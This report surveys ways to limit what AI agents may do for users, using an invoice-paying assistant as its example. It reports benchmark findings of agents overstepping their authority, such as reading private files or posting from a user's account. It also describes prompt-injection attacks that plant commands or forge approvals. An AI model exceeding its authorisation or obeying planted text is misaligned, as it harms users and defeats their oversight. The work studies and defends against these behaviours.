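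4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed envelope, which ties the figure to the query that produced it.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, the condition and the arithmetic, and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to the card.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone called John, Chase asks the user about that payment. She doesn't have to approve the balance query or the calculation, because her task implies both. Another task, to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", implies a search of recent transactions and permits a refund only to the account that sent the money.

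Sharma and colleagues distinguish what the user has authorized from a general spending limit. If a firm caps payments at $500 and the user says "pay $100", the agent isn't allowed to pay $499. By the same reasoning, the owner's €4,000 is the most the assistant can spend on the March invoices, and if they come to less, it can't spend the rest.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without an extra question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred the agent to a file or message. For example, "check and update my rent payment" didn't give the new rent. After the researchers filled in such gaps, all 100 tasks ran without an extra question.

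The perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the fuller versions, most of the descriptions were unambiguous, and two of the researchers judged whether the slices were correct. PAuth relies on each server's model to translate the task correctly. Because the server permits nothing by default, a mistranslation will usually cause an unnecessary question, but it could in principle allow a wrong payment. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every server involved receives the text of the task.

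The March goal would probably count as a vague task. Its amounts are in emailed attachments that a language model has to read, and PAuth treats what the model reads as unknown values that no payment can match, so the bank would ask the owner about each payment. PAuth's restricted language also has no explicit loops, so "every March invoice" has to be written as a definite series of payments. The assistant could avoid most of the questions by reading the invoices first and giving her a task to sign that lists each payee and amount.

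### Session policies that can only shrink

Zhu and Wang put a gateway in front of the firm's tools and have it issue a certificate for each request. The certificate lists the kinds of action, resources and effects that are permitted, and when the permission expires. The gateway first hides tools the request doesn't need. It then checks the details of each call, so if a user asks for an entry of 23.50, the agent can't create one for 2350. Only the user's own authenticated message can produce a certificate. An invoice containing the words "export all records" can influence the model's plans, but it can't add "export" to the permitted actions.

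A call goes through only if the firm's standing permissions allow it and the certificate covers it. The gateway always checks the standing permissions, so a faulty certificate can never add to them, but it can still allow more than the user requested. If the gateway misreads "show me the March invoices" as permission to pay them, and the firm's permissions include payment, an assistant that pays them stays within the firm's policy but goes beyond the request. Zhu and Wang therefore claim that the session can never exceed the firm's standing permissions, but that it stays within the user's request only if the certificate represents that request correctly and the gateway correctly estimates the effects of each call.

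A task with several stages would have several certificates. The first could let the assistant find and match the March invoices. The gateway would issue the payment certificate only after the owner had seen which invoices it would cover.

In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe actions. But in 9% to 27% of the cases involving an attack or a mismatch, it accepted a draft that went beyond the request. Zhu and Wang count these as failures because someone could approve the draft later. When they used the recorded failures to tighten the certificates, the system stopped accepting such drafts but became considerably less useful. They wrote the tasks and the correct certificates themselves, without independent annotators.

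*Progent* (2025) describes a system of the same name that allows or forbids tool calls according to rules about the tool and its inputs. Some rules apply to every session, and a language model can generate others from the user's query and revise them as results come in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result could lead Progent's model to relax the rules when it revises them. According to Muruaga, Progent's developers have since added a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to compare each new rule set with the old one. Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, but changes that widen them need explicit approval.

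A policy that can only shrink can block necessary work when the job changes. Suppose the assistant discovers halfway through that it can match one invoice only by reading the delivery notes, which its session policy excludes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that the authority a task needs can grow, shrink or change in kind during a session. Giving the agent whatever it now needs would be unsafe, because an attacker who alters its plan also changes what it needs. The paper proposes adjusting the agent's authority as the task's needs change, up to a fixed limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) has a similar design, in which an agent starts with a small baseline and can gain more authority up to a limit set by its owner. The owner could put the delivery notes inside that limit and the payroll outside it. This is more practical than asking her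 about every change, but it only helps if she chose the limit well.

### How often agents overstep

All these systems restrict the agent from outside. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents keep to their instructions when nothing stops them from doing more. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, healthcare and software development. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it, and one or more actions it didn't authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. This instruction authorises the agent to read the forum but not to post from the user's account.

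The agents worked in a simulated environment where the unauthorised action was technically possible but never necessary. A simulated user answered questions but didn't volunteer warnings. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the combinations of model, effort and framework, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework.

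| Model | Overstepped at low reasoning effort | Overstepped at high reasoning effort | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Claude Sonnet 5 worse. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the job didn't mean they had stayed within bounds. Gemini sometimes overstepped without finishing. When asked to find a sales target in its workspace, it searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

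Zhang and colleagues built 14 kinds of pressure into the tasks. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings:

- a request with no clear stopping point;
- a phrase with two plausible readings;
- an expired instruction that still seems to apply;
- aims that the agent can't satisfy together;
- a standing setting that conflicts with the current request.

Another seven are ordinary features of the surroundings:

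- relevant-looking information from another session;
- more material than the model can keep track of;
- a tempting item next to the task;
- a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route;
- documentation that no longer matches the software;
- a change in unwritten social rules;
- a person without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable.

The remaining two are attacks, in which planted text either commands the agent directly or forges an approval.

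In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack, though the researchers don't give a rate for each kind of pressure. The difference may be partly because developers have put a lot of work into training models to resist planted commands. Whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm made no clear difference, with rates of 17.9% when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't. A test that looked only for damage would therefore miss many of these failures.

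Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may be more likely to ask in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. In 68% of the runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

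Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, although they say a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one. They built every task around a known failure and put the agent under pressure to repeat it. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, and no run lasted much more than five minutes, so they could have missed other kinds of overstepping. The results are better evidence that current models can't be relied on to limit themselves. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times for each combination of model and framework, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs in 24.3% of cases.

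### Can rules capture an ordinary request?

Someone who accepts the case for outside limits may still doubt that anyone can write the right ones. No list of rules will settle in advance what "clear the March invoices" requires when a supplier has sent a corrected bill or half a delivery arrived broken. Even people who know all the facts can disagree about what an instruction covers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, while the AI judge classed the extra details as harmless context.

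Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants an overly broad permission even for an unambiguous instruction like "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". They are right that clearer wording wouldn't fix OAuth, but their own system needs clear wording to work well. Other research shows the same dependence. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), which tests credentials limited to one task, specifies the permitted actions and resources for each task by hand and doesn't try to infer them from the instruction. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of their certificates is the main remaining bottleneck.

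However, the rules only need to identify the part of the goal that the assistant may carry out without checking, as long as everything else goes back to the owner. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that developers sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. For example, the assistant might match invoices by itself, propose any payment where the bill and the order differ, and never change a supplier's bank details. Developers would also have to specify when the agent must ask a question or hand over to a person. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners but haven't yet tested it on real systems.

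Clarifying questions work best for doubts the assistant can recognise. It can ask whether "March" refers to the invoice date or the due date, and Zhu and Wang's gateway requires such a question when its confidence in an interpretation is low. But a model that confidently misreads the request won't ask. A narrow default gives some protection then, because the gateway refuses anything the rules don't clearly cover. Muruaga's results suggest it will also refuse some legitimate work.

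Confirmation lets the owner catch a misreading that neither the assistant nor the gateway has detected. Before submitting the payments, the assistant shows her the seven suppliers, the amounts and the total. She can strike out the corrected bill, and her approval then applies to specific payments that a bank can check. One list is much easier to review than many separate prompts, but Sharma and colleagues' security argument still depends on her reading it carefully. She also has to be available. If the list reaches her on Friday evening and she doesn't look at it until Monday, the assistant will miss the deadline even though it stayed within its authority.

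## How can a standing policy authorise actions in advance?

The owner couldn't check a list of payments when the €180 bill arrived in July, so the assistant's authority to pay it had to come from the policy she wrote before her holiday. Whether the policy gives enough authority depends on what it contains and on what the software checks each time it acts.

### The parts of the invoice policy

A standing policy needs seven parts, and the owner's has five of them.

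| Part | In the owner's policy | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The owner, for the firm | Nobody can tell whether the rule binds the firm or who may change it |
| Trigger | An invoice arrives | The model decides for itself when to act, or never acts |
| Conditions | Approved supplier, under €500, matches an order | Anyone who sends a bill gets paid |
| Permitted action | Pay the invoice | The assistant might also dispute the bill, or forward it to a stranger |
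| Limits | €3,000 a month | Many small payments, each correct under the rule, empty the account |
| Cases to refer to a person | None | The assistant ignores awkward invoices or improvises |
| Review date | None | Payments continue after the firm's suppliers or prices have changed |

The €500 condition applies to each invoice, while the €3,000 limit applies to all payments combined. According to its documentation, the payments vendor Dakota won't let a customer add a payee to a rule unless the rule has an overall ceiling. Without one, if each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend, although nobody has changed an amount. For example, if the owner had written "up to €1,000 a month for each approved supplier" and there were five suppliers, the assistant could spend €5,000 a month, and approving a sixth would raise that to €6,000.

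Conditions are only useful if someone can check them. "Approved supplier" works if the firm keeps a list, but "reliable supplier" leaves the decision to the model. The wording also affects who pays for a mistake. American Express plans to protect cardholders from errors by registered shopping agents, but it may refuse claims where the customer's intent is subjective, as with "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

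The owner also left out what should happen to a €520 bill from an approved supplier. The assistant might ignore it, and the supplier might stop deliveries while she is away. Or it might decide that €520 is close enough and pay the bill. She could fill both gaps with two more sentences: "Refer to me any approved supplier's invoice that fails a condition or gives new bank details. Stop paying on 30 September unless I renew this."

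### A standing grant that can't act by itself

The simplest way to run this policy is to give the assistant a bank token that works for months. A thief who copied the token could also use it for months, and a rule the owner changed in August might not affect a token the bank issued in June. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound, which splits the grant of authority in two. A long-lived "standing delegation" records what the owner has authorised, but the assistant can't use it to pay for anything. It only lets the software issue a short-lived "task delegation" for each run.

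If the assistant ran every weekday at nine, AgentBound would work like this:

1. Before her holiday, the owner signs the standing delegation. It identifies the assistant and sets its widest possible scope, how often it runs and a final expiry date.
2. She also signs a "constitution", a document with her rules for the assistant's behaviour, such as when it must ask her first. Each new version of the constitution has its own number.
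3. At nine, the software checks the standing delegation and fetches the current version of the constitution.
4. It issues a task delegation for that morning. This contains an identifier, a scope no wider than the standing one, the time of issue, an early expiry time and a hash of the constitution. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document.
5. The assistant deals with the invoices under the task delegation, which then expires. The next morning, the software starts again at step 3.

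If the owner hears on holiday that Weber has delivered faulty goods, she can add a rule against paying Weber. The next run will follow it without her having to authorise the assistant again. A stolen task delegation is of little use after its run ends. The design is for agents that work at intervals, so an assistant that reacted to each invoice on arrival would need a new task delegation every time.

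### How three authorities reach one verdict

A task delegation doesn't guarantee that a payment will go through, because Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound checks three authorities before each action. The first is the delegation, which covers what the agent may access and spend. The second is the owner's constitution. The third is a "site action contract", which describes what the action does on the service that carries it out, including its risk and whether anyone can reverse it.

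Each authority returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. Suppose Weber's €180 bill is within the delegation and the bank's contract permits the payment, but the constitution requires a review whenever a supplier's bank details have changed. If Weber's details have changed, the assistant must wait for the owner's review before paying. All the authorities' constraints also apply together, so if the delegation allows payments of up to €500 and the constitution up to €400, the assistant can pay at most €400.

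The owner's approval satisfies a requirement for review, but it can't override a denial. If the delegation doesn't cover payroll, tapping "approve" on a salary payment won't authorise it. She would have to change the delegation. Similarly, an intent declared for a single goal can narrow an existing grant but not widen it.

After each decision, AgentBound produces a signed receipt, which contains:

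- the action, with its resource, details and stated risk;
- the identifiers of the delegation, constitution and site contract that applied, with the constitution's hash;
- each authority's verdict;
- the final outcome;
- two signatures.

The agent signs first. AgentBound then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature, so any later change would show. In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign that its delegation permits, but version 3 of the constitution requires review. The receipt therefore records "review" as the outcome and a person's approval as the remaining requirement. An auditor who has the receipt, the public keys and the documents it refers to can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. This would show whether AgentBound applied the rules correctly to the action as the record describes it, but not whether Weber's invoice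 was genuine.

Kaul and colleagues haven't reported any test results, but they have designed a benchmark in which each scenario has a known correct verdict. They plan to measure how often AgentBound reaches that verdict, how many violations get through, whether receipts verify and how much delay the checks add. They would also run it with and without the constitution and the site contracts. They assume that no action can bypass the checkpoint and that the signing keys are safe, and they don't try to stop planted instructions from manipulating the model. They built the system so that the strictest verdict wins, but they can't yet show how well it works with constitutions that ordinary owners write.

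### Why each request still needs a decision

AgentBound fetches the owner's latest rules, but those rules may rest on an outdated judgement of how far to trust the assistant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the agent's current authority depend on the evidence that supports it. The principal declares a ceiling, *A*, which is the most the agent may do. What it may do at time *t* is its "effective-authority envelope", which Shajari defines as:

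*A*<sub>eff</sub>(*t*) = *F*(*A*, *X*, *E*\*, *C*, *P*)

*X* is the current state of the system and its surroundings, *E*\* is the evidence that is currently valid and applicable, *C* is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and *P* is the risk policy. The rule *F* that combines them must never exceed the ceiling, so the envelope may allow only requests that *A* also allows.

Evidence can be valid but not apply to current conditions. In Shajari's example, tests have shown that a trading agent works well in calm markets. During a severe disruption, the results are still valid, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. Its envelope might shrink to smaller positions, or to recommendations only, even though nobody has changed the agent or its credentials. Similarly, if the firm has tested its assistant only on invoices in German and a supplier starts billing in Polish,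 the assistant could keep its authority to propose payments to that supplier but lose its authority to make them.

Even an up-to-date envelope doesn't authorise a particular payment, because it covers kinds of action and their limits. Whether the assistant may pay Weber €180 this morning also depends on facts about that request, such as whether the order is still open and how much of the €3,000 is left. Shajari separates four questions that a single "authorised" label would run together:

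- Does the envelope, together with any conditions specific to this action, permit the request as submitted?
- Has the envelope changed since the software approved the request?
- Have the approvals or other facts behind that one decision changed, even if the envelope hasn't?
- Can the system stop the action if something changes just as it takes effect?

To answer the second question, Shajari gives each version of the envelope a number, called an epoch. Suppose the software approves a trade under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A gateway that compares epochs will reject the queued trade instead of sending it to the broker on the strength of the earlier approval. The trade then needs a new decision under epoch 42, even though no one has edited the policy. By the same reasoning, the owner's policy determines which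 payments the software may approve, but the software still has to approve each one.

Shajari tested the system only on scripted scenarios in simulated trading. The gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. He didn't test stronger protection at the moment an action takes effect, and the design can only respond to changes it detects. It is still unclear how a firm would write *F* for invoices, or for anything less measurable than trading.

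### Buying while the buyer is away

A shop that receives an order from an agent can't see what the customer asked the agent to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard meant to give the shop proof of that request. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, the Alliance's working groups are drawing on both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Version 0.2 of AP2 added "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent makes while the customer is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale.

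The buyer does her part before she leaves. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts two "open mandates", so called because they don't yet refer to a particular purchase. One constrains what it may buy and from which merchants, and the other constrains the payment, such as the budget and the card. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, then displays them. She approves them with a fingerprint or similar check, and the trusted surface signs them. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them. (IBM's account of the first version, *AI gets a wallet*, uses the older terms "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

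Later, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate for that checkout and presents it with the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checking among several parties. The merchant checks the checkout against the buyer's constraints on goods and merchants. The credential provider, which supplies the payment credential, checks the payment against the payment constraints, as does the card network if one is involved. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. All of them must use deterministic code, so the model that chose the shoes does not determine whether they meet the constraints.

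In one of the documentation's examples, the buyer allows a red or a blue pair of shoes, plus one pair of socks. The red shoes with the socks would pass, but both pairs of shoes with the socks, or the red shoes alone, would fail. A constraint such as "near the main stage" is harder to check. If the merchant isn't sure it can meet the buyer's wishes, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the buyer has to come back and approve the actual purchase.

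Most of these mandates are closer to a single goal with a delay than to the owner's invoice policy. The agent must not present the same open mandate again unless the merchant or payment provider has rejected the previous attempt. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and a sample mandate for a pair of gold trainers lasts an hour. An optional recurrence setting is closer to a standing policy because it lets an agent reuse a payment mandate, for example once a month up to 12 times, though someone then has to track earlier uses. A monthly setting wouldn't suit the owner, who may have several bills in one month, so she would need a mandate for each supplier or the "on demand" setting. Her suppliers would also have to issue signed checkouts instead of emailing invoices.

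AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the buyer wants. If the agent misunderstands her and drafts the wrong constraints, every later check will compare the purchase with the wrong mandate. The protection against this is that she reviews the constraints on screen before she signs.

Real use is only beginning. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a live purchase in which an agent bought a coffee on instructions its user had given in advance. A separate pilot in Singapore let a firm's agent buy digital services within limits the firm had set. These trials show that the parts can work together, but buying a coffee is too simple a task to test a policy much.

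### Notify, question and review

When a policy doesn't settle a case, the agent has to involve a person. Chase describes three ways an event-driven agent can do this, each requiring something different from the person.

With "notify", the agent tells the owner about something important but takes no action, because it has no authority to deal with it. For example, it might tell her that a supplier she hasn't approved has sent a final demand, but it still has no authority to act if she doesn't reply.

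The agent uses "question" to ask for a fact or preference it needs to continue. For example, if an invoice matches two open orders, the assistant could ask which one it belongs to. Her answer helps it apply the policy, but she hasn't agreed to anything outside it.

With "review", the agent prepares an action and waits for the owner to approve it, edit it or explain what to change. Chase suggests that developers hard-code this step for actions they consider dangerous, so that the model can't skip it. If the owner approves a €520 payment the agent has prepared, she authorises only that payment, and her €500 condition still applies to the next invoice.

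Referral depends on someone seeing the message. LangChain first sent its agents' messages through Slack, where a backlog soon built up if people missed a few, so it built a separate inbox that lists every open item. Its software also saves the agent's state so the agent can wait for an answer. That helps if the owner replies in the evening, but if she has switched off her phone for two weeks, the €520 bill will go unpaid all that time unless she has named someone else to decide.

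### An experiment on rules that users write

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people who write their own rules are better protected than people who answer one prompt after another. The study had 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day, which included email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling.

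Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

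| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model reviews first (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. Writing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but it didn't reliably save time over one short day.

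Most of the rules required the agent to ask, so they didn't authorise or forbid anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group let 148 overreaching actions through. Participants approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control.

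The experiment doesn't establish why people with "ask" rules approved so much. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the comparison of approval rates leaves out anyone who had chosen "never". That omission can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the people assigned at random.

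Two features of the design limit what the results imply for someone like the owner. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, so an action outside the task counted as overreach even if the participant welcomed it. Rules set by 31 people produced a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 approved the call, and few of them would consider that a failure of protection. The rules were also very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass she hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have worked well. The owner's policy is much more specific, with a list of suppliers, an amount and a matching order.

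Breadth can't be the whole explanation, however. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up that day, and "ask" let them decide case by case.

Even a decisive rule can fail if the software that applies it makes mistakes. Yan built a separate classifier that uses a language model to categorise tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The study of participants used categories that Yan had checked by hand, so these errors didn't affect its results.

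### Cases the author didn't foresee

The people who chose "ask" had a good reason, because nobody can foresee every case a policy will cover. The owner didn't think of the split delivery or the supplier that changed hands, though her wording covers both.

Narrower conditions help, but mostly because they exclude a lot. If the owner limits the policy to six named suppliers and to bank accounts the firm has already paid, the assistant will refuse some ordinary invoices along with many strange ones, and it won't be refusing the strange ones because of what makes them strange. A condition aimed at split deliveries, such as a weekly maximum per supplier, would work better, but she would only write it if she had already thought of the problem.

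If a policy begins in July with a cap of €3,000 a month and stops on 30 September, the firm can lose at most €9,000, even if every payment is a mistake. The owner can decide whether to accept that risk without foreseeing what the mistakes will be. Without a stop date, the possible loss grows by €3,000 every month.

Referral works well for invoices that fail a condition, but badly for those that pass every condition by accident. If a delivery is split and both halves match, the assistant has no reason to ask about it. Someone else may notice the problem, as when an AP2 merchant calls the buyer back because her request is unclear, but a supplier who profits from the ambiguity won't raise it. A weekly list of completed payments would at least give the owner a chance to spot the two Weber bills and query them.

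More referrals also mean more decisions for a person who may not make them carefully. Participants in Yan's experiment were present all day and still approved two-thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent them. Yan suggests that software could learn from such decisions. If an owner had approved several messages to one recipient, it could propose a rule that allows messages to that recipient and keeps asking about others. She would then need less foresight, because the rules would be narrow and cover cases she had already seen. But if she had approved the messages carelessly, the new rule would go on allowing them without asking her, so she would need to check the proposal more closely than any of the prompts that led to it. Yan also suggests one-time exceptions, which would let the owner pay the €520 bill without changing her policy.

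For small supplier invoices, the objection supports setting tight limits and referring unusual cases to the owner, who can reasonably let the assistant pay the rest. The objection has more force where a mistake is hard to reverse or to measure in money. If the policy let the assistant send out customers' records, a monthly cap wouldn't do much to contain the harm, and it would be safer for the assistant to prepare the message and wait for the owner's approval.

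## How long should authority last, and what should end it?

A stop date of 30 September would limit what the owner's invoice policy could cost her, but the date would stay the same whatever happened before then. Other rules could end the assistant's authority sooner, either after a set number of payments or when the money runs out, the assistant finishes the job, circumstances change, or the owner doesn't renew it.

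| What ends the authority | The goal: clear the March invoices | The standing invoice policy | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Useful as a backstop (Friday) | Useful as the latest time for a review | It can fall in the middle of a job, or long after the reason for the job has gone |
| A number of uses | Works once the assistant has found seven invoices to pay | Works badly, because the number of invoices varies | A €20 payment counts the same as a €490 one |
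| A spending limit | Useful (€4,000) | Essential, and best as an overall total | It doesn't matter who gets the money |
| Completion | The best fit | Never happens, because another invoice can always arrive | Somebody other than the agent has to confirm it |
| A change in circumstances | Seldom needed for a job of a few days | Essential | The software has to detect the change |
| Failure to renew | Unnecessary | Useful, because silence ends the authority | Payments stop even if the owner is only busy |

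When the assistant reaches the €3,000 monthly cap, payments pause until the next month, but the policy doesn't end. The assistant's authority then returns without anyone deciding that it should.

Limits on spending and number of uses also depend on accurate records. Suppose €400 of the monthly cap is left and two copies of the assistant each receive a €300 invoice. If both check the total before either pays, both payments go through and the firm is €200 over its limit. To prevent this, the software needs to keep one shared total and reserve the money before each payment. A valid token doesn't show how much of the cap is left. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes systems that track shared limits, past actions and withdrawn grants to determine whether delegated authority is still valid.

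Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that a grant of authority should end when nothing justifies it any longer, whatever its intended lifespan. They see an end date as a practical control that limits how long a system can keep using a grant after its justification has gone. On this view, the owner's policy needs an end date mainly because she can't count on anyone noticing when it is no longer justified.

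### When the token and the task end at different times

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses authorisation decay, in which a credential stops matching the task behind it as time passes. If the bank's token lasts until Friday evening and the assistant pays the last March invoice on Wednesday, the token can still be used to move money for two more days. Bucci and colleagues call any action taken between the end of the task and the token's expiry "ghost execution", because the token passes every check although its purpose has ended.

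A token can also expire too early. If it lasts an hour, the assistant might pay four of the seven suppliers and then lose access, perhaps without learning whether the fourth payment went through. A longer lifetime makes this less likely but lets the assistant keep access for longer after it finishes. Since nobody knows in advance how long paying the invoices will take, no fixed lifetime solves both problems.

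Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound checks the standing delegation before it issues each short-lived task delegation. Without that check, a refresh only extends the credential. Bucci and colleagues point out that refreshing a token at three in the morning doesn't reauthorise a job that somebody set up at nine.

Approvals can also become outdated. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) finds that a stored approval can still match a later action after the context in which it was given has changed.

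Surapani and colleagues' list of events that should lead to revocation contains no dates. It includes the end of the task, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool, a new prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls and signs of planted instructions. They also propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension is useful because many of these events turn out to be harmless, and the agent can resume work after someone has checked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly calls for continuous validation of permissions and automated revocation.

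### How much the invoice policy can spend before the next review

The most the assistant can spend before a review is the monthly cap multiplied by the number of months in the grant.

| Length of the grant | Most the assistant can spend before the next review | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | €3,000 | 12 |
| One year | €36,000 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No maximum (€36,000 after one year, €180,000 after five) | 0 |

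Each figure is the most the firm could lose, and it would lose that much only if every payment was wrong and nobody noticed. Halving the maximum loss means renewing the authority twice as often.

The table also assumes the grant starts on the first of a month. If a one-month grant runs from 15 July to 14 August and the cap resets on 1 August, the assistant could spend €3,000 in late July and another €3,000 in early August. A one-year grant from 15 July falls in 13 calendar months, so its maximum is €39,000. The owner could prevent the extra spending by adding an overall limit, such as "and no more than €3,000 before I renew".

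### Why changed bank details should suspend the policy

Suppose Weber, an approved supplier, sends a €450 invoice in July that matches an open order but gives a new account number. The policy is far from expiring, and the assistant has spent only €600 of the month's €3,000. The payment meets every condition the owner wrote. The invoice might be genuine, or someone who has broken into Weber's email might have copied a real bill and changed the account.

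When the owner approved Weber, she approved payments to a company whose account the firm already knew. The new account number removes that reason for trusting the payment, whether it arrives on the first day of the grant or the last. A shorter grant would reduce the number of payments a fraudster could collect, but it wouldn't stop the first one, and neither would the spending limit.

The assistant should therefore suspend payments to Weber until someone has checked the new account. The bookkeeper could call Weber on a number the firm already had. An email to the address on the invoice wouldn't be enough, because a fraudster might answer it. If the change is genuine, payments can resume under the same policy. The assistant can keep paying the other suppliers in the meantime, but if the firm finds that someone has tampered with its mailbox or supplier list, it should suspend the whole policy.

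### Permissions that outlive one step of a task

A permission can also go stale within a single task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studied coding agents that need a file for one step but keep access to it until the whole job ends. He built a program called PORTICO that sits between the model and its tools and enforces a contract written before the task begins. In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over to a second:

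1. At first, the agent can use only the first file, its test and the testing tool.
2. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file, for reading or editing it, and until PORTICO closes the grant.
3. The agent reads and edits the file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options shown to the model.
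5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The agent can't close or extend a grant by saying that it has finished. PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. In six scripted attempts to write to a file after the grant had closed, the other version carried out every write and PORTICO none. The result was the same in six cases where a Qwen model was told to reuse an old permission to change files, alter version-control data or send data over the network.

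These results show that PORTICO's revocation works, but a version that never revokes anything was bound to fail such tests. Santos-Grueiro says the follow-up cases don't estimate how often attacks would succeed. In 14 tasks on real software projects, the agent did nothing forbidden under any of the six arrangements he tested, even with full access. So the study doesn't show that agents often misuse leftover permissions.

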